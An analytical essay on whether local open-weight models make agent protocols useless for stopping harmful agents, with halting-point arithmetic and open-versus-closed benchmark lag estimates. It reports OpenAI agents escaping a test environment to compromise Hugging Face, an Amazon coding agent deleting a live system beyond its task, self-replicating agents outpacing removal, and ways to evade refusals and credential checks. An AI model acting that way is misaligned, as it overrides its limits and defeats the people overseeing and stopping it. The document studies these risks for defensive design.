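# Whether locally run open-weight models make agent protocol design irrelevant to stopping harmful agents

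## How AI agents run and what stopping them means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools and take many steps toward a goal. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model a task, carries out the actions its output calls for (a web search, a command, an email) and feeds back the results. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Some agents now interact with other agents through shared rules called agent protocols.

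Agents can do harm because someone directs them to or because they go wrong. One proposed safeguard is to design agent protocols so that others can recognise a harmful agent and shut it out. Critics reply that this will achieve little, since anyone can download a capable model, run it on their own computer and ignore the protocol. Whether they are right depends on what an agent needs to act and who can take it away.

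### One agent, step by step

Suppose a fraudster sets up an agent on a home computer to bill small companies for a service they never ordered. The elements of this hypothetical case are ordinary.

The fraudster starts by downloading a model as a file of weights, the billions of numbers that are fixed by training and determine what the model outputs. Running the model takes computing hardware, usually a graphics processor with enough memory, and a model server, which is a program that loads the weights and answers requests. The fraudster then needs a harness. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, a set of instructions from the chip maker, explains how to connect OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to a model server on the user's own machine, and add messaging channels and skills later. The instructions call for a server that can take in at least 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, to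 leave room for long sessions.

The agent then runs in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes as plan, act, observe, repeat. The harness passes the model the fraudster's instruction and a list of tools. The model outputs a plan and a request to search for plumbing firms in some city. The harness runs the search, which requires a network connection, and puts the results into the model's next input. A few rounds later, the agent may look up a firm in a company register, through a tool that someone else runs, or have a second agent draft the invoice. Finally, the harness logs in to an email account with a password the fraudster has supplied. An email company delivers the message, and if the victim pays, a bank moves the money.

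The agent depends on the weights, hardware and harness in the fraudster's house, and also on things outside it: a network connection, other people's tools and agents, and the services where its actions take effect.

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines, Perez (2026) emphasizes the difference between output and action. When a user tells a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, which the program with access to the account must carry out. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection work on it whatever the model outputs. Perez worries in part that a capable model might resist its own shutdown. With the fraudster's agent, the resistance comes from the person running it, who controls the program and wants it to keep going. Stopping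 the agent then depends on halting points, the components that somebody else holds and can withdraw.

### Closed or open, hosted or local

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives the usual definitions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A closed model's weights are private, and users reach it only through interfaces its developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

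Where a model runs is a separate question from whether its weights are open. A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and the harness exchanges text with it over the network. A local model runs on hardware that the agent's operator controls. Closed models are hosted. Open-weight models can be hosted or local, and much of their use is hosted. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hosted models, found that open models had reached about a third of this hosted usage by late 2025. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that businesses often use open-weight models as hosted services, and that price, speed and reliability vary between providers offering a model under the same name.

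None of this shows how much people run models locally. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter's data cover only models offered through its service. Developers design models with under 15 billion parameters (weights) to run on ordinary computers, and the data don't count these models when people run them themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can use released weights on their own computers or in cloud accounts. Cloud accounts are a middle case. When someone loads a private copy of a model onto a rented server, no model provider reads the requests, but the cloud company can still switch the server off.

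The table sets out who, apart from any court or police force, could withdraw each thing the fraudster's agent needs.

| Component | Closed model, hosted | Open-weight model, hosted | Open-weight model, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Nobody, once copies are out | Nobody, once copies are out |
| Computing hardware | The developer or its cloud supplier | The hosting company | Only the operator |
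| Harness | The operator, or a company selling the agent as a service | The operator, or a company selling the agent as a service | Only the operator |
| Network connection | Internet provider | Internet provider | Internet provider |
| Tools and other agents | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them |
| Services where actions take effect | Email companies, banks, websites | Email companies, banks, websites | Email companies, banks, websites |

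Moving from a closed model to a local one changes the top half of the table and leaves the bottom half as it was.

### What a provider can do to a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can monitor what users ask, filter requests and answers, ban users, and withdraw the model. In an earlier post on managing open-weight models, AISI stresses that whoever deploys a closed model fully controls the points of access.

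Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows several of these powers in use within one month. The company released it on June 9, 2026 behind classifiers, programs that sort requests by content. According to Perez, they diverted anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. On June 12 the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every customer because, Perez explains, it could not sort users by nationality. Agents built on Fable 5 then had no model until it returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass that prompted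 the order.

Such an agent could have been running again soon, because many harnesses work with more than one model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that 9 of the 13 agents made for businesses let the user choose the model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that a buyer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one string of text. Withdrawing a hosted model therefore stops only the agents that need that model, since the rest can switch to another.

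A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of these powers. According to AISI's July 2026 analysis, developers of closed models can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access, and withdraw the model. AISI describes releasing the weights as a permanent loss of these abilities. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

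AISI says developers cannot apply monitoring, classifiers and bans "universally" once weights are public, but a company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor and ban its own customers. A banned customer can switch to another host or run a private copy. The customer may give up some capability by doing so, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones (by four to seven months in hacking, on AISI's tests).

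### Agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to outside tools and data. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced it in 2024 because a model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. The project's announcement of its July version reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, each request is independent of the others and names the tool in its header, so a gateway in front of the tool can allow or refuse the call without reading the rest of the request.

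Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. The calling agent finds the other through an Agent Card, a file that lists what the agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The caller can access the card and the progress of a task, but not the other agent's tools, memory or model. A2A by itself therefore gives a caller no way to tell whether an agent is running on a closed, hosted model or on somebody's desktop.

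*Agent Network Problem Statement* (Teodor, 2026) notes that MCP and A2A both build on HTTP, the protocol of the web. In practice, an agent needs a public address before others can contact it this way, and most home computers lack one. AXL, from the company Gensyn, lets agents on home machines reach each other directly over an encrypted mesh of computers, which also carries MCP and A2A messages. Ortega, in *Introducing AXL*, describes a demonstration in which research agents on separate graphics processors shared their results with no central coordinator or shared server. AXL is a peer-to-peer protocol, so it has no central registry or server whose owner could cut an agent off.

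A decentralised network of agents still depends on infrastructure that other people operate. Each machine in the mesh needs an internet connection. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol that lets two agents verify each other and exchange encrypted messages with no central authority. But it runs mainly on web servers and on DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, and these also need operators.

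The fraudster's agent can send an email with an ordinary password and doesn't need an agent protocol. Rules written into MCP or A2A could affect it only when it calls someone else's tool or hands work to another agent.

### Three meanings of stopping

Stopping an agent can mean ending its computation, cutting it off from others, or blocking its effects. An agent's haltability (how reliably someone other than its operator can stop its harmful activity) can be near zero in one of these senses and quite high in another.

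Ending the computation means that the model stops producing output or the harness stops running. A provider can do this itself for a model it hosts. For a local model, someone has to switch off, seize or break into the machine, and even then the operator can start again elsewhere from another copy of the weights.

An agent that others have cut off keeps running, but its messages no longer get through. An internet provider can disconnect the house where the agent runs, or a tool's owner can refuse its calls. Other agents may also refuse to deal with it because a registry has removed it or an issuer has revoked its credential, and protocol design can help most with this kind of refusal. The agent can still damage anything it can reach, such as files on its own machine.

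Blocking an agent's effects leaves it running and connected. For example, a spam filter catches the false invoices, or a bank freezes the account that receives the payments. The people doing this don't need to know what model the agent uses or where it is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those days, Hugging Face could not have asked anyone to end the agents' computation because it did not know whom to ask. It would have been in the same position if the attack had come from a local model.

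The drawback is that every target has to do its own blocking. If one firm filters out the false invoices, the agent can write to the next firm on its list. Perez makes the general point that halting an activity at one site may leave it running at another, and that no single party can stop an entire agentic system. Stops of any kind also seem to be rare. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. Those incidents include deepfakes and self-driving cars, so they are weak evidence about local agents. However, in the cases where a stop was possible but absent, the technical capacity to stop the system was mostly what was missing for agents, while legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational and economic harms.

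Stopping an agent in any of the three senses also does not undo harm the agent has already done. If the fraudster's computer shuts down this afternoon, the companies that paid this morning have still lost their money.

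## The argument that local models make protocols irrelevant

Someone who doubts that protocols can help against the fraudster's agent could put the case in five steps.

1. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. An operator can run the model on a private machine with any harness, where no company can watch the agent or switch it off.
3. A protocol's rules bind only those agents whose operators keep to them.
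4. An operator who intends harm will run a local model and ignore the rules.
5. So the design of agent protocols makes no difference to whether others can stop harmful agents.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has over 3 million downloads a month, and that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove safeguards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025), which argues for building protective protocols, concedes that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs locally.

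The problem starts at step 3, which doesn't specify whose software contains the rules. A fraudster can delete a rule from their own software, but other parties can enforce rules in theirs. A company register, for example, can refuse searches from agents without a valid credential, whether or not the fraudster agrees. Chan and colleagues rely on rules that other parties enforce. A certification system could warn other agents to avoid uncertified ones, much as browsers flag websites without encryption, and an agent that fewer parties will deal with can do less damage. Step 5 follows only with the added premise that a harmful agent needs nothing from anybody who enforces the rules, which is true for only some harms.

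There is another gap between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 is about people who intend harm, but step 5 covers every harmful agent, including one that causes harm its user would want to stop.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The five steps conflate a weak claim, that no protocol can end the computation of a determined operator's local agent, with a strong one, that protocol design has no effect on the ability to halt agents.

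The weak claim follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. Protocols govern messages, and the graphics card in the fraudster's house keeps running whether or not anyone answers. Barnett (2026) gives detailed reasons to accept this claim in *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. He classes the release of a dangerous model's weights as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, which a government might be able to find, but a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. The weights of the top open models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. If a released model can run on machines that no government monitors, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from using it.

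Barnett confines this to what he calls catastrophically dangerous models, meaning those that could cause harm on a huge scale, help build a model that could, or become one if modified. He proposes early measures (tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated) and does not discuss agent protocols. Protocols would not help against some of the harms he has in mind. A person who asks a local model for help designing a weapon gets the answer without involving any other agent or tool. The false invoices are different because each one has to reach a victim.

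A case from outside AI shows that the weak claim can be true of a system while outsiders still have a large effect on what the system does. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency so that observers cannot tell who paid whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses this case to argue that punishing a person may have no effect on a running system. But it also cites research which found that sanctions had sharply reduced the volume of transactions, because intermediaries complied. That pressure came from law rather than protocol design, so the case does not show that a protocol would have done as well.

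The claim that local models make protocol design irrelevant is literally false if even one protocol makes one harmful agent easier or harder to stop. A more defensible claim is that protocol design affects how easily harmful agents can be stopped, but too little to matter. Whether that is right depends on who else could stop the agent.

### Four combinations of model and protocol

In a mediated protocol, agents find each other or pass messages through a system, such as a registry, whose operator can cut an agent off. A peer-to-peer protocol has no such operator. Either kind of protocol can be used with a hosted or local model, which gives four combinations. The table shows who could withdraw the model or access to the protocol in each. Internet providers and the services where agents' actions take effect can intervene in all four.

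| | Mediated protocol | Peer-to-peer protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Model provider; owner of the registry or server | Model provider |
| Local model | Owner of the registry or server | Nobody |

Suppose the fraudster uses a hosted model and lists the agent in a registry so that it can hire other agents. The provider can ban the account, and the registry's owner can delist the agent. These powers overlap, but the fraudster can quickly get around a ban by switching to another provider's model, while the agent will still be missing from the registry. If the protocol is peer-to-peer instead, only the provider can intervene. It receives all the text that the harness sends to the model, so it may well notice the invoices, but its ban covers only its own service, and no central party passes the ban on to others.

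With a local model and a mediated protocol, the registry's owner can still delist the agent, which keeps running but has more trouble finding helpers. The critics' argument is really about the last combination, a local model on a peer-to-peer protocol. Even there, every other agent on the network can refuse to deal with the fraudster's agent if it can tell that agent from the rest, which depends on the protocol's design.

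Hosting does not guarantee that anyone can stop an agent, either. In *Sovereign Agents* (February 2026), Hu and Rong ask who holds "override power", the ability to intervene decisively when something must stop. They argue that an agent's ability to keep running depends on its infrastructure. If it runs on an ordinary cloud service, the cloud company can end it, however independently it acts. But the same agent could run on computers rented out by many separate owners, inside sealed chips that hide its workings even from the machine's owner. If it also paid for them from a cryptocurrency wallet to which only it held the key, no single party could end it.

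Their closest example is Spore.fun, where agents issue their own tokens to pay for computing and can spawn new agents. The original developers cannot terminate these agents. They contrast it with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received a $50,000 Bitcoin investment from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Truth Terminal depended on an X account that the platform could have suspended.

This partly supports the critics, because it means an agent can be beyond any single party's reach without running locally. It also counts against the strong claim. If the same agent is easier to stop on one kind of infrastructure than on another, then the people who design the infrastructure affect how easily it can be stopped. Most of the protocols in these examples handle computing and payment rather than messages between agents, but the same reasoning applies to messaging protocols. The designers of AXL,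 the peer-to-peer mesh, left out a central registry, and with it a point where agents could be halted.

Critics reasonably reply that once one unpoliced network exists, a malicious operator can choose it, whatever rules the other protocols contain. This helps the operator only if the parties they need also use that network, so a fraudster who needs to reach plumbing firms gains nothing from a network that no plumbing firm uses.

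### The arithmetic of halting points

Suppose that each halting point has some probability p of stopping the agent, and so a probability 1 − p of failing. If the halting points succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one works is therefore

P(halt) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π means "multiply together for every halting point i". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same product for layers of computer security, where an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. Subtracting the result without the protocol from the result with it gives the protocol's marginal gain:

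Gain = p_protocol × Π(1 − p_other)

The protocol helps only with the agents that everyone else fails to stop. The next table uses invented figures and gives the protocol a 0.5 probability of stopping an agent in every case.

| Other halting points | Share of harm that passes through the protocol | Harm stopped without the protocol | Harm stopped with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider at 0.9 | All | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
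| None | All | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | A fifth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Banks and email companies at 0.6 | All | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Banks and email companies at 0.6 | A fifth | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Under the assumptions in the first two rows, local models make protocol design more important, contrary to the critics' argument. With a good provider in place, the protocol adds only 0.05 because there is little left for it to catch. Without a provider, as with a local model, it adds 0.5, ten times as much.

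The gain is smaller in the other rows. If only a fifth of the harm passes through the protocol, the gain is 0.1, and this is a share of the harm rather than a chance of stopping the agent altogether. The second row also assumes that nobody else can intervene, which is rarely true. If the calculation includes banks and email companies again and most of the harm bypasses the protocol, the gain is 0.04, about the same as with a provider.

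### When the operator can rewrite the client

All these calculations assume that the protocol works half the time even when the operator wants it to fail. That is plainly wrong for one kind of protocol. Suppose a rule requires every client (the program an agent uses to send messages) to check a list of revoked credentials and stop sending messages if its own is listed. The fraudster controls the client and can delete the check. The probability that the protocol works then drops to nearly zero, and the protocol's gain drops with it, whatever the other numbers are.

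Rewriting the client achieves much less when the receiving side makes the check, because a fraudster cannot produce somebody else's digital signature by editing software at home. But the fraudster could get a new credential instead. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warns that users could easily attach identifiers to their own agents, so independent bodies may have to certify which ones are valid. Such bodies can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without. A fraudster can also benefit from having several identities. Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using multiple fake accounts to play computer-generated music.

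An operator can also avoid the protocol by having an agent use a website as a person would, clicking and typing, instead of going through the interface meant for software. A service that also deals with people and ordinary programs will struggle to require an agent's credential from everything that connects. An operator can therefore reduce both the share of harm that passes through the protocol and the protocol's chance of stopping that share.

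This puts the operator at a disadvantage. *Visibility into AI Agents* predicts that many users will keep choosing software interfaces because they are more convenient and efficient. A fraudster whose agent has to pose as a person on every site may still succeed, but probably with fewer invoices a day.

### Whether halting points fail independently

The product formula also assumes that halting points fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same assumption in AI safety, where combining independent techniques can reduce a 1% chance of failure to one in ten billion. Most of that improvement disappears if the techniques tend to fail in the same situations.

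Without the assumption, the protocol's gain is the chance that everyone else fails, multiplied by the chance that the protocol works *given* that everyone else fails. With the provider at 0.9 and the protocol at 0.5, the gain can range from 0, if the protocol stops only agents that the provider would have stopped anyway, to 0.1, if it stops every agent that the provider misses. The figure of 0.05 is the midpoint of that range.

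The true figure is probably in the lower half. A stolen identity could get the fraudster past the checks of a provider, a registry and a bank. The provider and the registry's owner may both rely on a complaint from the same victim to discover the fraud. Both may also use language models to screen for fraud, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A message that fools one screening model may then fool the other.

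This gives critics a stronger argument than their original five steps, though it depends on a guess about who runs harmful local agents. People who run a model at home to escape a provider are probably also the ones who would rewrite a client or buy a stolen credential. The protocol's 0.5 chance of stopping an agent might then be a fair average over all agents but much too high for local ones. If it stopped only one in twenty local agents, its gain with no provider would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

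### Cooperative, malicious and absent operators

Suppose an accountant runs an agent locally to keep clients' files private, and hidden instructions on a web page cause it to send out wrong invoices. The accountant would want it to stop and has no reason to tamper with the client software, but may not know that anything is wrong. It hardly matters in this case that the model is local, because an identifier on the invoices would let a recipient report the agent to its owner, and a registry could suspend it in the meantime. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from the parties an agent deals with could partly make up for the lack of monitoring of local agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users of open-weight models to lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

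Failures under cooperative operators can be serious. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution. The service was out for 13 hours. The paper puts detecting agents that exceed their instructions inside an institution ahead of detecting agents that escape and gather resources, because the first kind needs only capabilities that already exist. The Amazon agent was not a local one, but an agent on a company's own server could make the same mistake. A tool that refused to delete a live system without a person's approval could prevent it, since nobody would be trying to bypass the refusal.

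A malicious operator will look for the combination with the fewest halting points and will rewrite whatever can be rewritten. A local agent is also harder to detect. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and found that outsiders can observe less as an agent moves from the cloud to a private machine. The most reliable sign they identified is traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, and a fully local agent sends none. Harder detection lowers every probability in the formula, because people rarely stop an agent they haven't noticed. That leaves the receiving side, meaning the tools, agents, banks and inboxes that the harm has to pass through.

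Some agents may have no operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, considers agents that trade, collect their earnings in their own wallets and continue after their owner dies. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels leading to such independence. At the first, a person supplies the money and accounts and can easily shut the agent down. At the second, the agent's expected revenue covers its operating costs, but whoever hosts it can still shut it down. At the third, the agent copies itself to new hosts, and at the fourth it also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

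The formula is weak at the third level because it treats stopping as a single event. According to Qu and colleagues, a family of copies persists when new copies start faster than others can remove existing ones. If hosts removed eight copies a day and the agent started ten, the family would grow even though each removal worked. Similarly, a fraudster could keep the agent running despite successful removals by restarting it under a new name every morning.

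Qu and colleagues admit that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite a test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects, but it dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. They conclude that control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That is close to the critics' position, and it concedes a lot, because people who want to stop harmful agents care about how many keep running.

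An agent without an operator has no one to run it on a home computer. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative design, has such agents buy time on hosted open-weight models with cryptocurrency, without opening an account. Because they must keep renting models and paying for them, they depend on other people's protocols more than the fraudster's agent does.

This helps explain how Hu and Rong, in their May paper, start from premises much like the critics' but reach the opposite conclusion. They describe an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a person to give orders to, and an "incapacitation gap", where the person is known but cannot stop the system. Laws that work by giving someone orders fail in both cases. They conclude that the rules should be part of the protocol, so that forbidden actions do not execute. Under one draft Ethereum standard, for instance,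 other participants cannot discover an unregistered agent.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that these rules govern only agents that enter the protocol, and that agents may move to a more permissive blockchain. They consider this manageable because the people who build such systems are fewer and easier to find than the people who deploy agents. That seems plausible for agents that run on blockchains and need them to get paid, but it does little about an agent that needs only a graphics card and an email password.

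### What argument alone cannot settle

How much a protocol adds against local agents is an empirical question. It depends partly on whether a model that fits on a private machine is good enough to do the harm in question. If a particular fraud needs a frontier model, the model's provider can help stop it, and the protocol matters less. It also depends on how much harm passes through parties that could check a credential, which will differ between false invoices, hacking and weapons advice, and on how many harmful agents are run by determined operators rather than careless ones.

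The protocol's probability is just as uncertain, and 0.5 may be too high for current protocols. An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it and refuse agents without one, and Chan and colleagues treat adoption as a challenge for all infrastructure of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour is less mature.

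The easiest way to raise the figure is for tools and services to reject every agent that does not come from an approved company, but this would shut out the accountant along with the fraudster. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that it would also push people towards a few large providers, whose monitoring could be extremely invasive. Researchers can measure how much fraud such a rule would prevent, but people with different values would still disagree about whether that justified the harms.

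## Benchmark measurements of the gap between open and closed models

A provider can prevent a harmful task by banning users only while no open-weight model can do the task. The lag is the time from when a closed model can first do it to when an open-weight model can. Researchers estimate the lag with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions that they give to many models and score the same way. Estimates published between October 2025 and December 2026 range from two to ten months.

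### How to calculate a lag

The basic method is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, reached that level on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out.

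In symbols, let s be the best open-weight score on date t, and C(u) the best closed score on an earlier date u. Then

Lag(t) = t − (the first date u on which C(u) ≥ s)

The lag grows by a day every day, even if closed developers release nothing new. It drops when someone releases a better open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a similar method in October 2025. For each level of ability, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to catch up, then averaged the results. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch counted the lag from a later date. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted from the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Suppose an open-weight model exactly matches the current closed leader, which came out three months ago. The lag is three months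 under Raschka's rule and zero under Epoch's newer rule.

Scores are also noisy, so researchers must decide what counts as a match. For the May estimate, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, because the closed model can score higher in 95% of the samples and still count as matched.

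Whichever rule they use, researchers can measure only how long ago closed models reached the capabilities that open-weight models have now. Using that lag to predict how long a provider will keep control of today's best capabilities assumes that open developers will stay about as far behind.

### Estimates on general benchmarks

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the overall gap by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, and an analysis posted to an online forum around mid-2026 estimates it by comparing scores on 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result from a furniture assembly test in its list of studies.

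| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average (3 in the headline) |
| Epoch AI, same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Forum analysis, 9 public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis, 8 private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla, task lengths | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
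| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight model) | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch's October 2025 figure is an average over almost three years and is quite uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The average gap for 2026 is slightly longer, at four months, but it falls inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its calculation, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind.

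Epoch AI also reports the gap in index points, which averaged 8 in early 2026, up from 7 in the earlier estimate. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap looks rather short. This is partly because Epoch uses a lenient rule for ties. If an open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average gap rises from four months to six.

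The forum analysis measures the time between a closed model first crossing a benchmark threshold (usually every five percentage points) and an open-weight model crossing the same threshold. For example, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. Raschka's index gives R1 the same lag. Across about 110 crossings, the gap was smallest around R1's release and had since grown on both public and private tests.

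Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to this data and put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also found that the time horizons of open-weight models were doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. The difference in doubling times is not a good basis for a forecast, however, because the forum analysis found the gap growing and Mozilla calls its own computation a "simplified reproduction".

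Epoch's furniture test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture. AI scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If that rise was steady, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

### Why the estimates differ

Measurements of the gap differ most between public and private tests. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, or on close imitations, either deliberately or because they failed to filter them out of the training data. The forum analysis suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more. Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too low, partly because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

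Two other problems may have lengthened the lag on private tests somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosting companies instead of the developer, and some of those hosts run the models with subtle faults that lower their scores. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and this may have raised closed models' scores. These problems probably don't explain a lag almost twice as long, because they would have to affect most of the eight private tests.

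Another reason is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In *On Kimi K3*, a review of an earlier Moonshot model from July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot distilled K3 partly from Claude. He thinks K3 came closest to the frontier in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model works on tasks, and was further behind in pre-training, the initial stage on huge amounts of text. He cites a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. Distillation can shorten a lag but cannot eliminate it, because a developer has to wait for a better model before copying from it.

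Even for a single model, K3, estimates of the gap vary considerably with the method. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind and guessed six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Moonshot also ran K3's benchmarks at the maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than closed models use on similar tests. An operator who can't afford that much computing would get worse performance than the scores suggest.

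Public comparisons also leave out closed models that their developers have not released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and three months later Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "solidly behind" it. If researchers counted from the day a laboratory first had a capability, every lag would be longer. The public release date is the better starting point for comparing what is available to people who intend harm, because they cannot rent an unreleased model. A bank with early access to such a model would have a longer head start on local agents than the public figures show.

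The gap measured on any single day depends on who has released a model recently. Mowshowitz remarks that Chinese developers look one day further behind for every day they release nothing. On September 1, 2026, shortly after Kimi K3 became available, Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's average of 8 for the early part of the year. Epoch's figure is less sensitive to release timing because it averages over every day in the period.

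Amazon Ergo's lag of 177 days, or 175 when its weights came out on December 1, is long because Raschka was measuring the best open-weight model from the United States. Someone planning fraud can use the best open-weight model from any country, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is more relevant.

For an agent that has to work alone through an unfamiliar task, however, open models probably lag closed ones by closer to six to nine months than three. The tests that developers find hardest to train for show lags in about that range, and Epoch's index of hacking ability shows a lag of six to seven months. The main reason for doubt is that these estimates predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap on private tests too.

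### From months to task lengths

METR's time horizons are one way to translate a lag in months into what a local agent would fail to do. In METR's report of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that those of the best public models reached up to 27 hours.

If the best open-weight model today matches the best closed model of L months ago, the closed frontier has doubled L/3.6 times since then. So

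open horizon = closed horizon ÷ 2^(L/3.6)

| Lag | How many times shorter the tasks are | Implied open-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
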